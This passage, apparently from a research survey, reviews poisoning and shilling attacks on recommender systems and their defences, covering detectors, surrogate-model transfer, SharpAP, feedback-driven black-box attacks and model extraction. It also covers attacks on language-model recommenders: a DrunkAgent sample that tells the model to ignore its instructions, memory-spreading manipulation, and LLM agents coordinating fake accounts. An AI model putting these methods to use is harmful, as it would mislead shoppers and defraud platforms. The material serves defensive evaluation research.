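*IndirectAD* also includes a detector for the pattern its own attack leaves, which is an unusual number of accounts choosing the same two items. With fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users, the most effective version of the attack was also easier to detect. Halving the number of fake accounts made detection harder in every setting. *IndirectAD* presents this as a trade-off between effect and visibility, and does not conclude that the attack is undetectable.

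When the attacker and defender don't plan for each other, the result depends partly on luck. Fang and colleagues found that their detector tended to miss a larger share of fake users as the attacker added more, because larger groups of fakes were more varied. The detector also removed a few real users, who would then get no personalised recommendations.

An attacker who expects a detector can plan for it. In an early example, Li and colleagues designed an attack that imitated normal users. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* includes a detector that worked well, but adds that an attacker who knew which pattern it relied on could avoid that pattern. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) tests an attack in which software agents divide the work among accounts so that neither the individual profiles nor the group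 stands out. The attack lowered the accuracy, recall and precision of all five detectors in the study, two of which look for coordinated groups.

There may be a limit to what any detector can do with ratings alone. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) examines when a detector's reported accuracy can be trusted, and studies fake accounts that copy real users' profiles. Such copying is close to Burke and colleagues' "perfect knowledge attack", and it leaves very little evidence for a detector to use, however carefully its designers trained it.

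Many newer detectors are tested on attacks that were absent from their training data, but an unseen attack isn't necessarily adaptive. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to check whether an account's choices make sense given the items' titles and descriptions. It reports good results on six attacks and on others the detector had not seen. These results show that the detector generalises, but an attacker who knew about the check might choose different items to get past it. The detector in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) catches accounts that rate the target one step below the maximum, but this is a known way of evading older detectors and isn't adapted to the new one.

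### GuardAgent and an attacker who has not heard of it

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) protects recommenders built on language models from sellers who promote an item by changing its title or description. The paper appeared in November 2026, ahead of a conference in February 2027.

GuardAgent keeps a list of written rules for recognising manipulated text. During its learning stage, it sees pairs of texts and has to pick the manipulated one in each. After three failures, a language model compares the texts, works out what the rules missed or wrongly penalised, and rewrites them. To judge a new text, GuardAgent applies the latest rules and looks up the three most similar labelled examples in its memory.

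Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on Amazon musical instruments and Yelp businesses. Six attacks altered titles by adding typos or punctuation, swapping words, appending positive words, or rewriting the whole title. The tests kept only alterations that got the item recommended to more users. GuardAgent caught 88% of these on Amazon, with 3% false alarms, and 68% on Yelp, with 1%. The best rival method caught 79% on Amazon and 65% on Yelp. GuardAgent was weakest on swapped words, which can look natural in a business name.

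The threat model is black-box. The attacker cannot see the recommender's architecture or parameters but can use public data, edit an item's text and watch how the recommendations change. It also wants to stay hidden. The threat model does not specify whether the attacker knows that a guard exists. In the experiments, the attacks used the settings from their original papers, so none was adapted to GuardAgent.

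GuardAgent's most impressive result also came against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. After learning from the six attacks, GuardAgent caught every example of a seventh, DrunkAgent, which it had never seen. DrunkAgent targets the memory of recommender agents. The sample that Yang and colleagues print is full of exclamation marks, openly tells the model to ignore its instructions, and claims that the product deserves the top ranking. GuardAgent's rules already covered odd punctuation and promotional claims. An attacker who expected the guard would have had good reason to write something less conspicuous.

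"Black-box" therefore describes what this attacker knows about the recommender but doesn't specify what it knows about the guard. A fuller test could keep the recommender secret and vary what the attacker knows about the guard. One attacker might know only that some guard exists. Another could see which of its listings the site rejects, as a real seller probably would. A third could have a copy of GuardAgent's rules, which would be readable because they are in plain language.

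Even an attacker who learns nothing from rejections could gain by trying again. If each successful manipulation had a 12% chance of passing, the rate on Amazon, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one in ten passing would be about 72%. Real attempts would not be independent, and a site could suspend a seller after a few rejections. The threat model should state the limit on attempts, since it is part of the attacker's capability.

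GuardAgent can also keep learning, which would force an attacker to adapt repeatedly. However, it needs correct labels showing which texts were manipulated. The experiments provided these labels, but a shop might not have them for manipulations that GuardAgent missed.

### Telling a robust defence from a weak test

When an attack fails, either the defence has removed the weakness or the attack didn't find it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suspect the second explanation when a one-step attack beats one that repeatedly improves its inputs, when random guessing finds harmful inputs that a directed search missed, or when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. They also suspect it when giving the attacker a much larger capability doesn't increase the damage, or when an attacker with no limit still sometimes fails. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats black-box success combined with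 white-box failure as a strong indication that a defence only obstructs the search.

These checks need some adjustment for recommenders. One such warning sign is that GCoAttack did less damage than TNA on FilmTrust, even though its attacker knew more. More fake accounts should normally do more harm, but they may also be easier for a detector to spot. A tester should therefore report the greatest damage found with any number of accounts up to the limit.

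A defence can pass all these checks and still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't cover every case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

The attacks also need checking. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats earlier advice to use adaptive attacks, include several kinds of attack, and confirm that each has run long enough to stop improving. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) add that faulty code and unequal computing budgets can distort comparisons between attacks, and offer a benchmark that ranks attacks under equal conditions. Unequal budgets could affect a comparison of GCoAttack with CoAttack,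 since GCoAttack trains three models and CoAttack trains one.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A defence might delay an attack on a recommender by days, but a seller may need to plan the attack only once.

Testers can also make a stronger test from their existing attacks by taking the best attack for each target before averaging. In an invented example, one attack gives two books hit ratios of 0.60 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.20 and 0.50. Each attack averages 0.35. An attacker who chose the better attack for each book would average 0.55, which is the figure that matters to the defender.

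A tester can measure how much knowing the defence helps an attacker by running one attack method twice with the same data, accounts and computing time, planning it first on an undefended copy of the recommender and then on a defended one. CoAttack and GCoAttack come close to such a pair. TNA is the obvious next attack to test this way against Triple Cooperative Defense, because it beat GCoAttack on FilmTrust without any knowledge of the defence and nobody in these studies planned it on a defended copy.

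## Attacks planned on a surrogate model

In the tests of CoAttack, GCoAttack and TNA, the attacker planned the fake accounts on its own matrix factorisation model, called a surrogate model, and relied on the victim recommender responding in much the same way. The attacker did know that the victim used matrix factorisation. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can use the same method, but the surrogate is then more likely to differ from the victim.

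For the publisher in the invented example, the attack would go like this:

1. Collect as many of the bookshop's public ratings as possible.
2. Choose a type of recommender, such as matrix factorisation, and train it on those ratings.
3. Plan the fake accounts on this surrogate, retraining it after each change to see how well the novel does.
4. Register the accounts at the bookshop and enter the planned ratings.
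5. Wait for the shop to train its own recommender on data that includes them.

The publisher trained the surrogate and knows everything about it, so step 3 can use any white-box attack. Better white-box attacks therefore also help outsiders, to the degree that attacks planned on a surrogate also work on the victim. This degree is called transfer. The basic method needs no feedback from the shop, but an attacker who can watch the shop's recommendations could also adjust the surrogate to imitate them.

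Attacks can transfer because both recommenders have to fit much the same ratings. If fifty accounts rate the novel alongside popular thrillers, most methods will learn that thriller readers may like the novel. Transfer should improve when the attacker has more of the victim's data, when the two models are more similar and when the attack is optimised more precisely, though experiments support the last of these only up to a point.

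### One surrogate and six victims

Tang and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer, using Gowalla check-ins from 13,100 users at 14,000 places. The attacker had all the training data and added 131 fake accounts, 1% of the number of real users. Each attack promoted five places at once, and a user counted as a hit if any of the five appeared in their top 50 recommendations.

The main surrogate was WRMF, a version of matrix factorisation for clicks that treats an empty cell as weak evidence of disinterest. The victims were WRMF itself and five other recommenders:

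- ItemAE compresses and reconstructs each item's record of clicks.
- Mult-VAE does the same for each user's record.
- NCF adds a neural network to matrix factorisation.
- CML recommends the items whose embeddings lie closest to the user's.
- ItemCF compares items directly and has no embeddings.

The table shows HR@50 before and after the attack planned on WRMF, for target places in the most visited 5% and in the least visited half.

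| Victim | Popular, before | Popular, after | Rise | Unpopular, before | Unpopular, after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.1014 | 0.1405 | 0.0391 | 0.0005 | 0.0183 | 0.0178 |
| ItemAE | 0.1043 | 0.1268 | 0.0225 | 0.0005 | 0.0139 | 0.0134 |
| NCF | 0.1177 | 0.1254 | 0.0077 | 0.0018 | 0.0175 | 0.0157 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.0957 | 0.1682 | 0.0725 | 0.0025 | 0.0114 | 0.0089 |
| CML | 0.1159 | 0.1595 | 0.0436 | 0.0019 | 0.0174 | 0.0155 |
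| ItemCF | 0.1498 | 0.2554 | 0.1056 | 0.0069 | 0.0194 | 0.0125 |

The attack promoted popular target places nearly three times as effectively on ItemCF as on WRMF, the model it was planned on. It had very little effect on NCF.

When Tang and colleagues kept the victim the same and changed the surrogate, the attack planned on the victim's own algorithm did the most damage, both for WRMF and for ItemAE. So an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm should usually use it as the surrogate. The same fake accounts can still do more damage to ItemCF than to WRMF, because some recommenders are easier to manipulate than others. The experiment included no attack planned on ItemCF itself, so we don't know how much more damage that would have done.

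These numbers partly support Tang and colleagues' warning that results may not carry over when the victim differs from the surrogate. Tang and colleagues also tested two groups of moderately popular places, which makes 20 combinations of target group and unfamiliar victim, and the hit ratio rose in all of them. The median rise was about 70% of the rise on WRMF for the same targets, but individual results ranged from 14% to 270%, and five were above 100%. A tester who attacked only WRMF would have correctly concluded that the other recommenders were vulnerable, but could have badly overestimated or underestimated the damage to any one of them.

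The precision of the optimisation also affected transfer. Using WRMF as the surrogate, Tang and colleagues planned one attack with Li and colleagues' approximate gradient and another by unrolling the last 10% of the training steps. The unrolled attack transferred well to every other victim, while the approximate one did much worse in most cases. With ItemAE as the surrogate, however, unrolling more steps usually did not improve transfer. Past some point, extra precision may only fit the attack more closely to the surrogate's quirks.

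Planning on a surrogate can also leave traces that don't show up in the surrogate. Tang and colleagues mapped the users' embeddings and found that the fake accounts planned on WRMF blended in with real users on WRMF's map but looked suspicious on Mult-VAE's. An operator could therefore examine its accounts with several types of model, since the attacker may have planned on only one.

### What planning adds to the fake accounts

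To measure whether a planned attack transfers to an unfamiliar victim, a tester has to compare it with a random attack that uses the same number of accounts. A higher hit ratio alone doesn't prove transfer, because accounts that give the target the top rating and fill in the rest at random will often promote the target too.

In experiments from 2018, Fang and colleagues planned their attack on a graph-based recommender, then tested the fake accounts on that recommender and on matrix factorisation. The table gives HR@10 for randomly chosen targets, with fake accounts equal to 3% of real users.

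| Data and victim | No attack | Random attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, graph-based | 0.0022 | 0.0038 | 0.0134 |
| MovieLens, matrix factorisation | 0.0104 | 0.0144 | 0.0169 |
| Amazon video, graph-based | 0.0019 | 0.1456 | 0.1828 |
| Amazon video, matrix factorisation | 0.0001 | 0.5771 | 0.5767 |

On MovieLens, planning added 0.0096 to the random attack's hit ratio when the victim was graph-based, but only 0.0025 when it used matrix factorisation. On the video data, the planned and random attacks each reached 58% of users of the matrix factorisation recommender, so planning added nothing. The planned attack reached a far smaller share of users of the graph-based recommender.

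The video dataset has about 4.5 ratings per item, and the attacker added 152 accounts that all gave the target the top rating. Fang and colleagues explain that matrix factorisation does poorly on items with so few ratings, and the added accounts made the target one of the few items with plenty of data. Knowing the algorithm could have helped little, since the crude attack already reached most users.

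In the grey-box test, Fang and colleagues planned every attack with the restart probability α at 0.3 and varied the victim's setting. The attack worked best when the victim also used 0.3, but at other values it still did much better than the random attack and the other simple attacks. A wrong guess about this one setting weakened the attack much less than a wrong guess about the whole algorithm might have.

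### Less data, or a different network

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* separately varied how much data the attacker had and how much it knew about the model. The victim combined matrix factorisation with a neural network. In the data tests, the attacker knew the victim's structure and added fake accounts equal to 5% of the number of users in MovieLens-1M. Hiding 70% of the ratings from the attacker lowered the targets' hit ratio by only about 7%. Hiding all the ratings made by 70% of the users had a slightly larger effect, lowering the hit ratio from 0.0099 to 0.0091. The hit ratio was 0.0017 before any attack, so each loss of data reduced the attack's effect by only about a tenth.

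An older attack that the study planned on plain matrix factorisation depended much more on data. Its hit ratio fell from 0.0060 with all the ratings to 0.0040 with 30% of them and 0.0035 with 30% of the users. Even with all the ratings, it did worse than the random attack, which makes almost no use of them and reached 0.0069 in every case.

Which ratings an attacker has may matter as much as how many. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* tests an attacker with partial data, who starts with ratings of the target item, adds other ratings by the same users, and keeps expanding from there. Such a sample is probably more useful than a random one of the same size. The paper also tests attacks aimed at a subset of the real users. On Amazon music data with 8,844 users and fake accounts equal to 3% of them, an attack aimed at all users reached a hit ratio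 of 0.4015. Aiming it at 400 users with a strong influence on predictions for the target raised this to 0.4172, while aiming it at 400 random users gave 0.3511. The attacker needed the full data to identify the 400 influential users, but the result suggests that many of the other ratings add little.

The 2021 study tested transfer between models by reusing its planned fake accounts after changing the number of layers in the victim's neural network. With fake accounts equal to 5% of users, the hit ratio for randomly chosen films in the small MovieLens dataset was 0.0151 on the original network and 0.0150 on the altered one. For unpopular films, it fell from 0.0206 to 0.0141. On music data from Last.fm, it fell from 0.0243 to 0.0214 for random artists but rose from 0.0161 to 0.0184 for unpopular ones.

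The planned attack was less reliable with few fake accounts. With seven fake accounts among the 701 Last.fm users, it reached 0.0068 for random artists on the original network, compared with 0.0048 for the random attack. On the altered network, the planned attack reached 0.0022 and the random attack 0.0024, so planning no longer helped.

Changing the number of layers is also a weak test, since the victim still has the same general design as the surrogate. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* objects that this demonstration of transfer is unrealistic, because the attacker knows the victim's architecture and has all its data. It also objects more broadly to assumptions about access to data, because companies restrict or deliberately blur what outsiders can collect. It lists ten of the 14 attacks it compares as needing the full table of ratings. That count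 is too high, since it includes the random attack, which needs only an average and a spread, and the 2021 attack, which worked almost as well with 30% of the ratings.

### SharpAP: planning for a model that resists the attack

If an attack can fit its surrogate too closely, an attacker could plan for models that differ slightly from it. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for doing this. Its attacker has all the ratings but knows nothing about the victim's algorithm, a combination that Xie, Yang and colleagues call "grey-box" and Tang and colleagues called "black-box".

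The method, SharpAP, is an extra step that an attacker can add to most attacks that follow a gradient. Each round goes as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the real and fake data.
2. Shift its parameters a small distance in the direction that weakens the attack fastest.
3. Improve the fake ratings so that they work better on the shifted model.
4. Discard the shifted model and start the next round.

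In symbols, the attacker chooses the fake data F to solve

min over F of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L_adv(Θ\* + Δ)

Θ\* is the surrogate's parameters after training on the real and fake data, Δ is the shift, and ε is the largest distance allowed. L_adv is low when the attack succeeds, so the inner maximum finds the nearby model on which the attack does worst. Adversarial training uses the same worst-case approach for defence.

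Xie and colleagues call the shifted model the "worst-case model", meaning the one on which the fake accounts do the least damage. This is the attacker's worst case, whereas robustness testing usually uses the term for the defender's. Like any other attack, SharpAP gives only a lower bound on the defender's worst case.

If ε is very small, the shifted model is almost the same as the surrogate and the extra step changes little, but too large a value produces a model that no longer makes sensible recommendations, so planning against it is pointless. A value of 0.05 worked best. The extra step lengthened the attack by Tang and colleagues by only about 4%, from 465 to 483 seconds.

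Xie and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If the victim's parameters Θ_v lie within distance ε of the surrogate's, then

L_adv(Θ_v) ≤ L_adv(Θ\*) + ε‖g‖ + cε²/2

Here g is the gradient of the attack's loss at Θ\*, and c limits how quickly that gradient can change. An ordinary attack reduces only the first term, while SharpAP also reduces the second, so a small change in the model should affect the attack less.

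The weak point is the assumption that the victim's parameters are close to the surrogate's. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change the recommendations, so two recommenders that make identical recommendations may have parameters that are far apart. A victim with a different architecture may not have matching parameters at all. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't establish that SharpAP will transfer to a different type of recommender, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

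Xie and colleagues used WRMF as the surrogate and added fake accounts equal to 1% of users. BPR, one of the new victims, learns to rank items a user chose above items the user didn't. LightGCN is a graph-based model that blends each embedding with those of its neighbours, and SGL and SimGCL add training tasks to similar models. The table shows the share of users who saw at least one of five targets in their top 20. "Standard" is the attack by Tang and colleagues.

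| Victim | MovieLens-1M: clean | Standard | With SharpAP | Gowalla: clean | Standard | With SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.0614 | 0.0743 | 0.0783 | 0.0119 | 0.0135 | 0.0142 |
| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0333 | 0.0434 | 0.0145 | 0.0160 | 0.0189 |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 | 0.0642 | 0.0099 | 0.0165 | 0.0213 |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 | 0.0229 | 0.0097 | 0.0161 | 0.0193 |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 | 0.0234 | 0.0110 | 0.0144 | 0.0162 |

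SharpAP raised the hit ratio in every row. On MovieLens-1M, it roughly tripled the attack's effect on LightGCN, increasing the rise in hit ratio from 0.0074 to 0.0225. The larger rise means that 60 fake accounts reached about 135 extra users. SharpAP helped much less on WRMF, where the standard attack already suited the victim. Xie and colleagues report gains of 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF over no attack, but the gains over the standard attack were 30% and 5%.

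The table also complicates the claim that ordinary attacks overfit to the surrogate model. Xie and colleagues base that claim on the top ten places of the MovieLens-1M lists, where the standard attack raised WRMF's hit ratio by 32% and those of three other victims by only 16% to 22%. On Gowalla, however, the same attack raised LightGCN's hit ratio more than WRMF's, by 0.0066 compared with 0.0016. The victims may differ in how easy they are to attack, so neither comparison shows how much less effective an attack is when planned on the wrong model.

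### SharpAP against defended models

Xie and colleagues then tested the fake accounts on MovieLens-1M recommenders with defences. One defence detected and removed suspicious accounts, another was the 2021 method of training on fake users, and the third used adversarial training that adjusts the size of the perturbation for each user. The tests combined these defences with two victim models, BPR and LightGCN, and three existing attacks, with and without SharpAP.

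All three defences reduced the damage from every attack. But in 17 of the 18 combinations, the attack with SharpAP did more damage to the defended recommender than the original attack did to the undefended one. On LightGCN, for instance, the standard attack reached an HR@10 of 0.0186 without a defence, while the attack with SharpAP reached 0.0216 against the strongest defence.

On LightGCN, the 2021 defence was much less effective against SharpAP than against the standard attack. It cut the standard attack's hit ratio from 0.0186 to 0.0170, but SharpAP's only from 0.0259 to 0.0253. Xie and colleagues report that the standard attack raised the clean hit ratio by 22%, which puts the clean figure at about 0.0152. The defence's robustness improvement (RI) is then about 0.5 against the standard attack and 0.06 against SharpAP.

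None of these attacks was adaptive, because the attacker planned them on an undefended WRMF model and knew neither the victim model nor the defence. An attack designed for a particular defence might do still more damage. SharpAP's accounts may also be harder to spot. On a map of LightGCN's embeddings, the standard attack's fake users formed tight clusters, while SharpAP's were scattered among the real users. But this was a single visual check, and a detector might find a pattern the map doesn't show.

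### What knowing the algorithm was worth

The best way to measure what an attacker gains from knowing the algorithm is to change only the surrogate and keep the victim and attack method the same. Xie and colleagues made this comparison possible by repeating their MovieLens-1M tests with LightGCN as the surrogate. For the five attacks without SharpAP, the next table gives the hit ratio in the top 20 when the attacker planned on the victim's own type of model and when it planned on the other type.

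| Attack | WRMF victim, planned on WRMF | Planned on LightGCN | LightGCN victim, planned on LightGCN | Planned on WRMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0743 | 0.0703 | 0.0532 | 0.0491 |
| RAPU | 0.0761 | 0.0721 | 0.0520 | 0.0503 |
| DADA | 0.0759 | 0.0733 | 0.0544 | 0.0539 |
| CLeaR | 0.0741 | 0.0727 | 0.0493 | 0.0484 |
| DDSP | 0.0771 | 0.0742 | 0.0538 | 0.0512 |

Attacks worked better in all ten comparisons when they were planned on the same type of model as the target, although some of the differences are within the variation between runs. Attacks planned on the wrong type still achieved between 64% and 96% of the effect, measured as the increase over the hit ratio before the attack (0.0614 for WRMF and 0.0417 for LightGCN).

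SharpAP reversed the result for LightGCN, and in these tests the better method helped the attacker more than knowing the algorithm did. All five attacks did more damage to LightGCN when planned on WRMF with SharpAP than when planned on LightGCN itself, with or without SharpAP. The best of them reached 0.0663, against 0.0624 for the best attack planned on LightGCN.

In these experiments, attackers who didn't know the algorithm lost at most about a third of their effect, and SharpAP could more than make up for that. The loss from missing data varied more, from about a tenth in the 2021 study to much more in the CoAttack tests on the small MovieLens dataset. The gap between informed and uninformed attackers should be smallest where the surrogate resembles the victim, the attacker has a good share of the ratings, or the data are so sparse that even random fake accounts succeed.

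Most of these tests remove only one kind of knowledge at a time. When Tang and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues changed the victim's algorithm, they still gave their attackers the complete ratings. The 2021 study let its attacker know the victim's structure when it withheld ratings. A real outsider may lack both, and the two losses could compound.

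## Attacks that learn from the recommendations themselves

An outsider who has neither the ratings nor the algorithm can still open accounts and see what a site recommends to those accounts. The publisher in the invented example could enter some fake ratings, wait for the bookshop to update its recommendations, check whether the novel now appears in the lists shown to its accounts, and choose the next ratings accordingly. Because the attacker learns from the target system, the attack need not depend on transfer from a surrogate model. But each check takes accounts and time, while a white-box attacker can plan the whole attack without interacting with the site.

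### Rewarding the fake accounts that work

Most attacks of this kind use reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of choices, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that preceded high rewards. According to *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022), PoisonRec, from 2020, was the first to use it against a black-box recommender. PoisonRec chooses each fake account's items one at a time from the whole catalogue, and learns only from the victim's recommendations.

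Chen and colleagues' own attack, KGAttack, narrows the search with public facts about items, such as a film's director, actors and genre. Films that share these often appeal to the same people. To promote the fifth *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, for example, KGAttack might add the first one to a fake account's history. At each step, it considers at most 200 films linked in this way to one already in the history.

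The attacker doesn't see the model or its training data, but it can read the recommendations of 50 "spy" accounts. After every three fake accounts, the program receives

reward = (spy accounts with the target in their top-K list) / 50

With a limit of 75 fake accounts, the program gets 25 rewards. Each fake account in the film tests has a history of 16 films, so the program has to work out from those 25 numbers which of more than 1,000 choices helped.

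The table shows HR@20 for unpopular targets on three datasets of films, books and music. The attacked system was PinSage, a graph-based recommender whose recommendations change as soon as new accounts join the graph, without retraining.

| Attack | Uses feedback | Uses item facts | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Target plus random items | No | No | 0.464 | 0.706 | 0.242 |
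| Target plus related items | No | Yes | 0.398 | 0.862 | 0.282 |
| PoisonRec | Yes | No | 0.610 | 0.930 | 0.442 |
| KGAttack | Yes | Yes | 0.672 | 0.934 | 0.452 |

On MovieLens-1M and Book-Crossing, fake accounts that combined the target with random items achieved more than two thirds of KGAttack's effect without any feedback. Feedback mattered most on Last.FM, where attacks without it barely raised the hit ratio. KGAttack improved on PoisonRec by 0.062 on MovieLens-1M and by 0.01 or less on the other two datasets. A version of PoisonRec that also used item facts came closer to KGAttack on MovieLens-1M, scoring 0.628.

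These hit ratios are much higher than those in earlier tests, but the recommender ranked only about 100 items for each user, so an item in a random position would make the top 20 for a fifth of users. On a site that ranked all 3,532 films in the dataset, the top 20 would cover only 0.6% of them. The short ranking also makes learning easier, because the target appears in the spy accounts' lists often enough for the rewards to be informative.

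The count of 75 accounts also leaves out the attacker's 50 spy accounts. Chen and colleagues took these from the dataset's real users, so they had genuine histories and brought the attacker's total to 125.

### What more feedback is worth

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) compares attackers who receive different amounts of feedback. In the attack, a seller makes changes to a product photo that are too small for shoppers to notice, sees how the product's score or position changes, and repeats. The recommender applies its existing model to each new photo, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for retraining.

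All the attackers could change the original photo in up to 20 small steps, since the changes became noticeable after that. The black-box attackers didn't know how the recommender worked, apart from the public image model it used to process photos. But they knew the target customer's purchase history and copied it into an account of their own.

On clothing data, the white-box attack got a randomly chosen product into a customer's top 20 in 91% of cases. The black-box attack succeeded in 58% of cases when the attacker saw the recommender's predicted scores and 53% when the attacker saw the full ranking. The test used 100 customer–product pairs, so the difference between 58% and 53% could easily be chance. When the attacker saw only the top 1% of the ranking, success fell to 23%. That 1% was still about 4,550 products, far more than most shoppers see.

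Attackers with less feedback sometimes did better. On electronics, the attacker who saw only the top 1% of the ranking succeeded in 50% of cases, while the one who saw the full ranking succeeded in 27%. The first attacker succeeded more often because it used a different procedure with two extra accounts. An attacker with the full ranking could have ignored most of it and used the same procedure, so 27% understates what that attacker could do.

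The black-box attacks required 640 photo uploads for each product, 32 at each of 20 steps. The white-box attacker could have done all its calculations privately and uploaded one photo.

### Copying the recommender

An attacker can also train a copy of the recommender on observed recommendations, a technique called model extraction, and use the copy as a surrogate model for planning white-box attacks. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to extract a model without any real users' data. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) extends the idea.

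The attack targets sequential recommenders, which predict a person's next item from the order of earlier ones. The attacker starts an artificial history with a random item, requests recommendations, adds one of the recommended items to the history, and asks again. Repeating this produces many pairs of histories and recommendation lists, and the attacker trains a copy of the recommender to return the same lists for the same histories.

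The 2021 method trained the copy to put items in the right order. Zhang and colleagues add a term that gives more weight to the top of the list. The item at position j receives the target probability

p(j) = exp(α^(j−1) / τ) / Σ_t exp(α^(t−1) / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions in the list, α controls how quickly an item's value falls with its position, and τ controls how strongly differences in value affect the probabilities. With their settings of α = 0.97 and τ = 0.5, the first item gets about 1.6 times the probability of the tenth and 6.7 times that of the hundredth. A copy trained this way loses more by getting the top of the list wrong, which is also where a promoted item has to appear.

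Zhang and colleagues use the copy to choose items to insert into existing users' histories, a form of profile pollution. They report that their attacks succeed more often and avoid detection better than those based on earlier extraction methods. But the attacker also needs logs of which items people chose together, so that the inserted items look natural. An outsider may have to rely on a shop's "customers also bought" pages.

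Extraction is easiest when the site has an interface that accepts any history and returns a list of recommendations. Without one, the attacker would have to build every artificial history by clicking on items from a real account.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders describe a person's history to a language model in words and ask it what to suggest next. The operator's standing instructions to the model, called the system prompt, are usually secret. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who knew neither the prompt nor the model, but could see 20% of the interaction data and make a limited number of queries.

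The PUDA attack uses a language model to guess instructions that would explain the histories the attacker can see, and keeps improving the best guesses. The attacker also makes small changes to those histories, collects the victim's recommendations for each altered version, and trains a surrogate model on them. The attacker then rewrites the target's title to resemble those of frequently recommended items, for example by adding "long-wearing" and a weight to the title of an eyebrow pencil, and plans fake histories that combine the target with popular products.

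With fake accounts equal to 2% of users, PUDA almost quadrupled the targets' HR@10 on Amazon beauty products, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. The best rival attack reached 0.0318%. If PUDA's rates hold for all 40,226 users, the attacker needed about 800 fake accounts to reach 12 more people. On book data, PUDA got no target into anyone's top ten, but it raised HR@50 from zero to 0.0657%. Another attack achieved the same HR@50 by adding stray punctuation to the titles.

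Zhao and colleagues don't count the queries, but an attacker who could see a fifth of the users in the beauty data and altered each of their histories once would need about 8,000 queries. The test may also have made copying easier than it would be in practice, because the surrogate and the victim were both versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model.

A different design gives each customer, and often each product, a written memory that a language model updates after every interaction. In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that false claims can spread through these memories. They gave an artificial user a memory with four unusual phrases, let it interact with some products, and removed the user after one round. By the fifth round, 38 of the 100 real users had at least one of the phrases in their own memories, compared with 2% in a run without the artificial user. Real attackers couldn't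 write directly into a user's memory, so Hao and colleagues designed an attack that uses only what a seller can ordinarily do.

VirusCascade is a black-box attack, but it doesn't learn from feedback. The attacker is a seller who knows only what is on public pages and in the recommendations to their own accounts. The seller studies why people like popular products and rewrites the target product's description to appeal to the same preferences. They also control five accounts for every 100 real users, and each account takes at most six actions, moving from popular products to the target. The seller then stops, and the recommender's own updates spread the new description's claims.

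Across three recommenders and two datasets, VirusCascade put the target in the top 20 of 100 products for an average of 38.4% of users. The strongest rival attack in each test averaged 19.9%, about what random ranking would give. Hao and colleagues report no figure for the target without an attack, so the exact rise is unknown, though it was probably large in some tests. With one recommender on the CD dataset, VirusCascade reached 37.4% of users and the ten rival attacks reached between 0% and 9.1%, so the target must normally have ranked far below average. With the same recommender on the film dataset, VirusCascade reached 24.0% and the others between 5% and 15%.

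### Language models as attackers

The attacker can use language models too. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* describes AGAS, an attack in which one language model directs a group of fake accounts and others run the individual accounts. In each of up to 18 rounds, the directing model chooses which accounts should explore, promote the target, behave like ordinary users or do nothing. It slows the attack down if the site seems to be ignoring the fake ratings.

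The attacks were tested on conventional recommenders. Against matrix factorisation on the small MovieLens dataset, AGAS raised the HR@10 of unpopular films from 0.18% to 4.00%. With the same number of fake accounts, PoisonRec reached 1.34% and AgentAttack, the best rival, reached 1.36%. AgentAttack also uses a language model. In a separate comparison, when both ran on Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.15% and AgentAttack 3.52%, so AGAS's advantage may be much smaller than the first result suggests.

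AGAS is described as black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's parameters or training procedure. However, its algorithm uses the complete table of genuine interactions to find items that link the target to receptive users. Fang and colleagues would still call this attacker black-box, but the attacker knows far too much to qualify under the definitions in *RecAD*.

### What the feedback costs

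The next table shows how the attacks performed on the tests described above. The hit ratios can't be compared between rows because the recommenders ranked different numbers of items.

| Attack | Knowledge | Accounts | Feedback | Hit ratio: before, best rival, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAttack (films) | Public item facts | 75 fake, 50 spy | 25 rounds, 1,250 lists | 0%, 62.8%, 67.2% (top 20 of about 100) |
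| Photo attack (clothing) | Image model, customer's history | 1 copy of the customer | 640 photo uploads, full ranking | Near 0%, near 0%, 53% (top 20) |
| PUDA (beauty) | 20% of interactions | 2% of users, about 800 | Not counted, perhaps thousands of queries | 0.0105%, 0.0318%, 0.0405% (top 10) |
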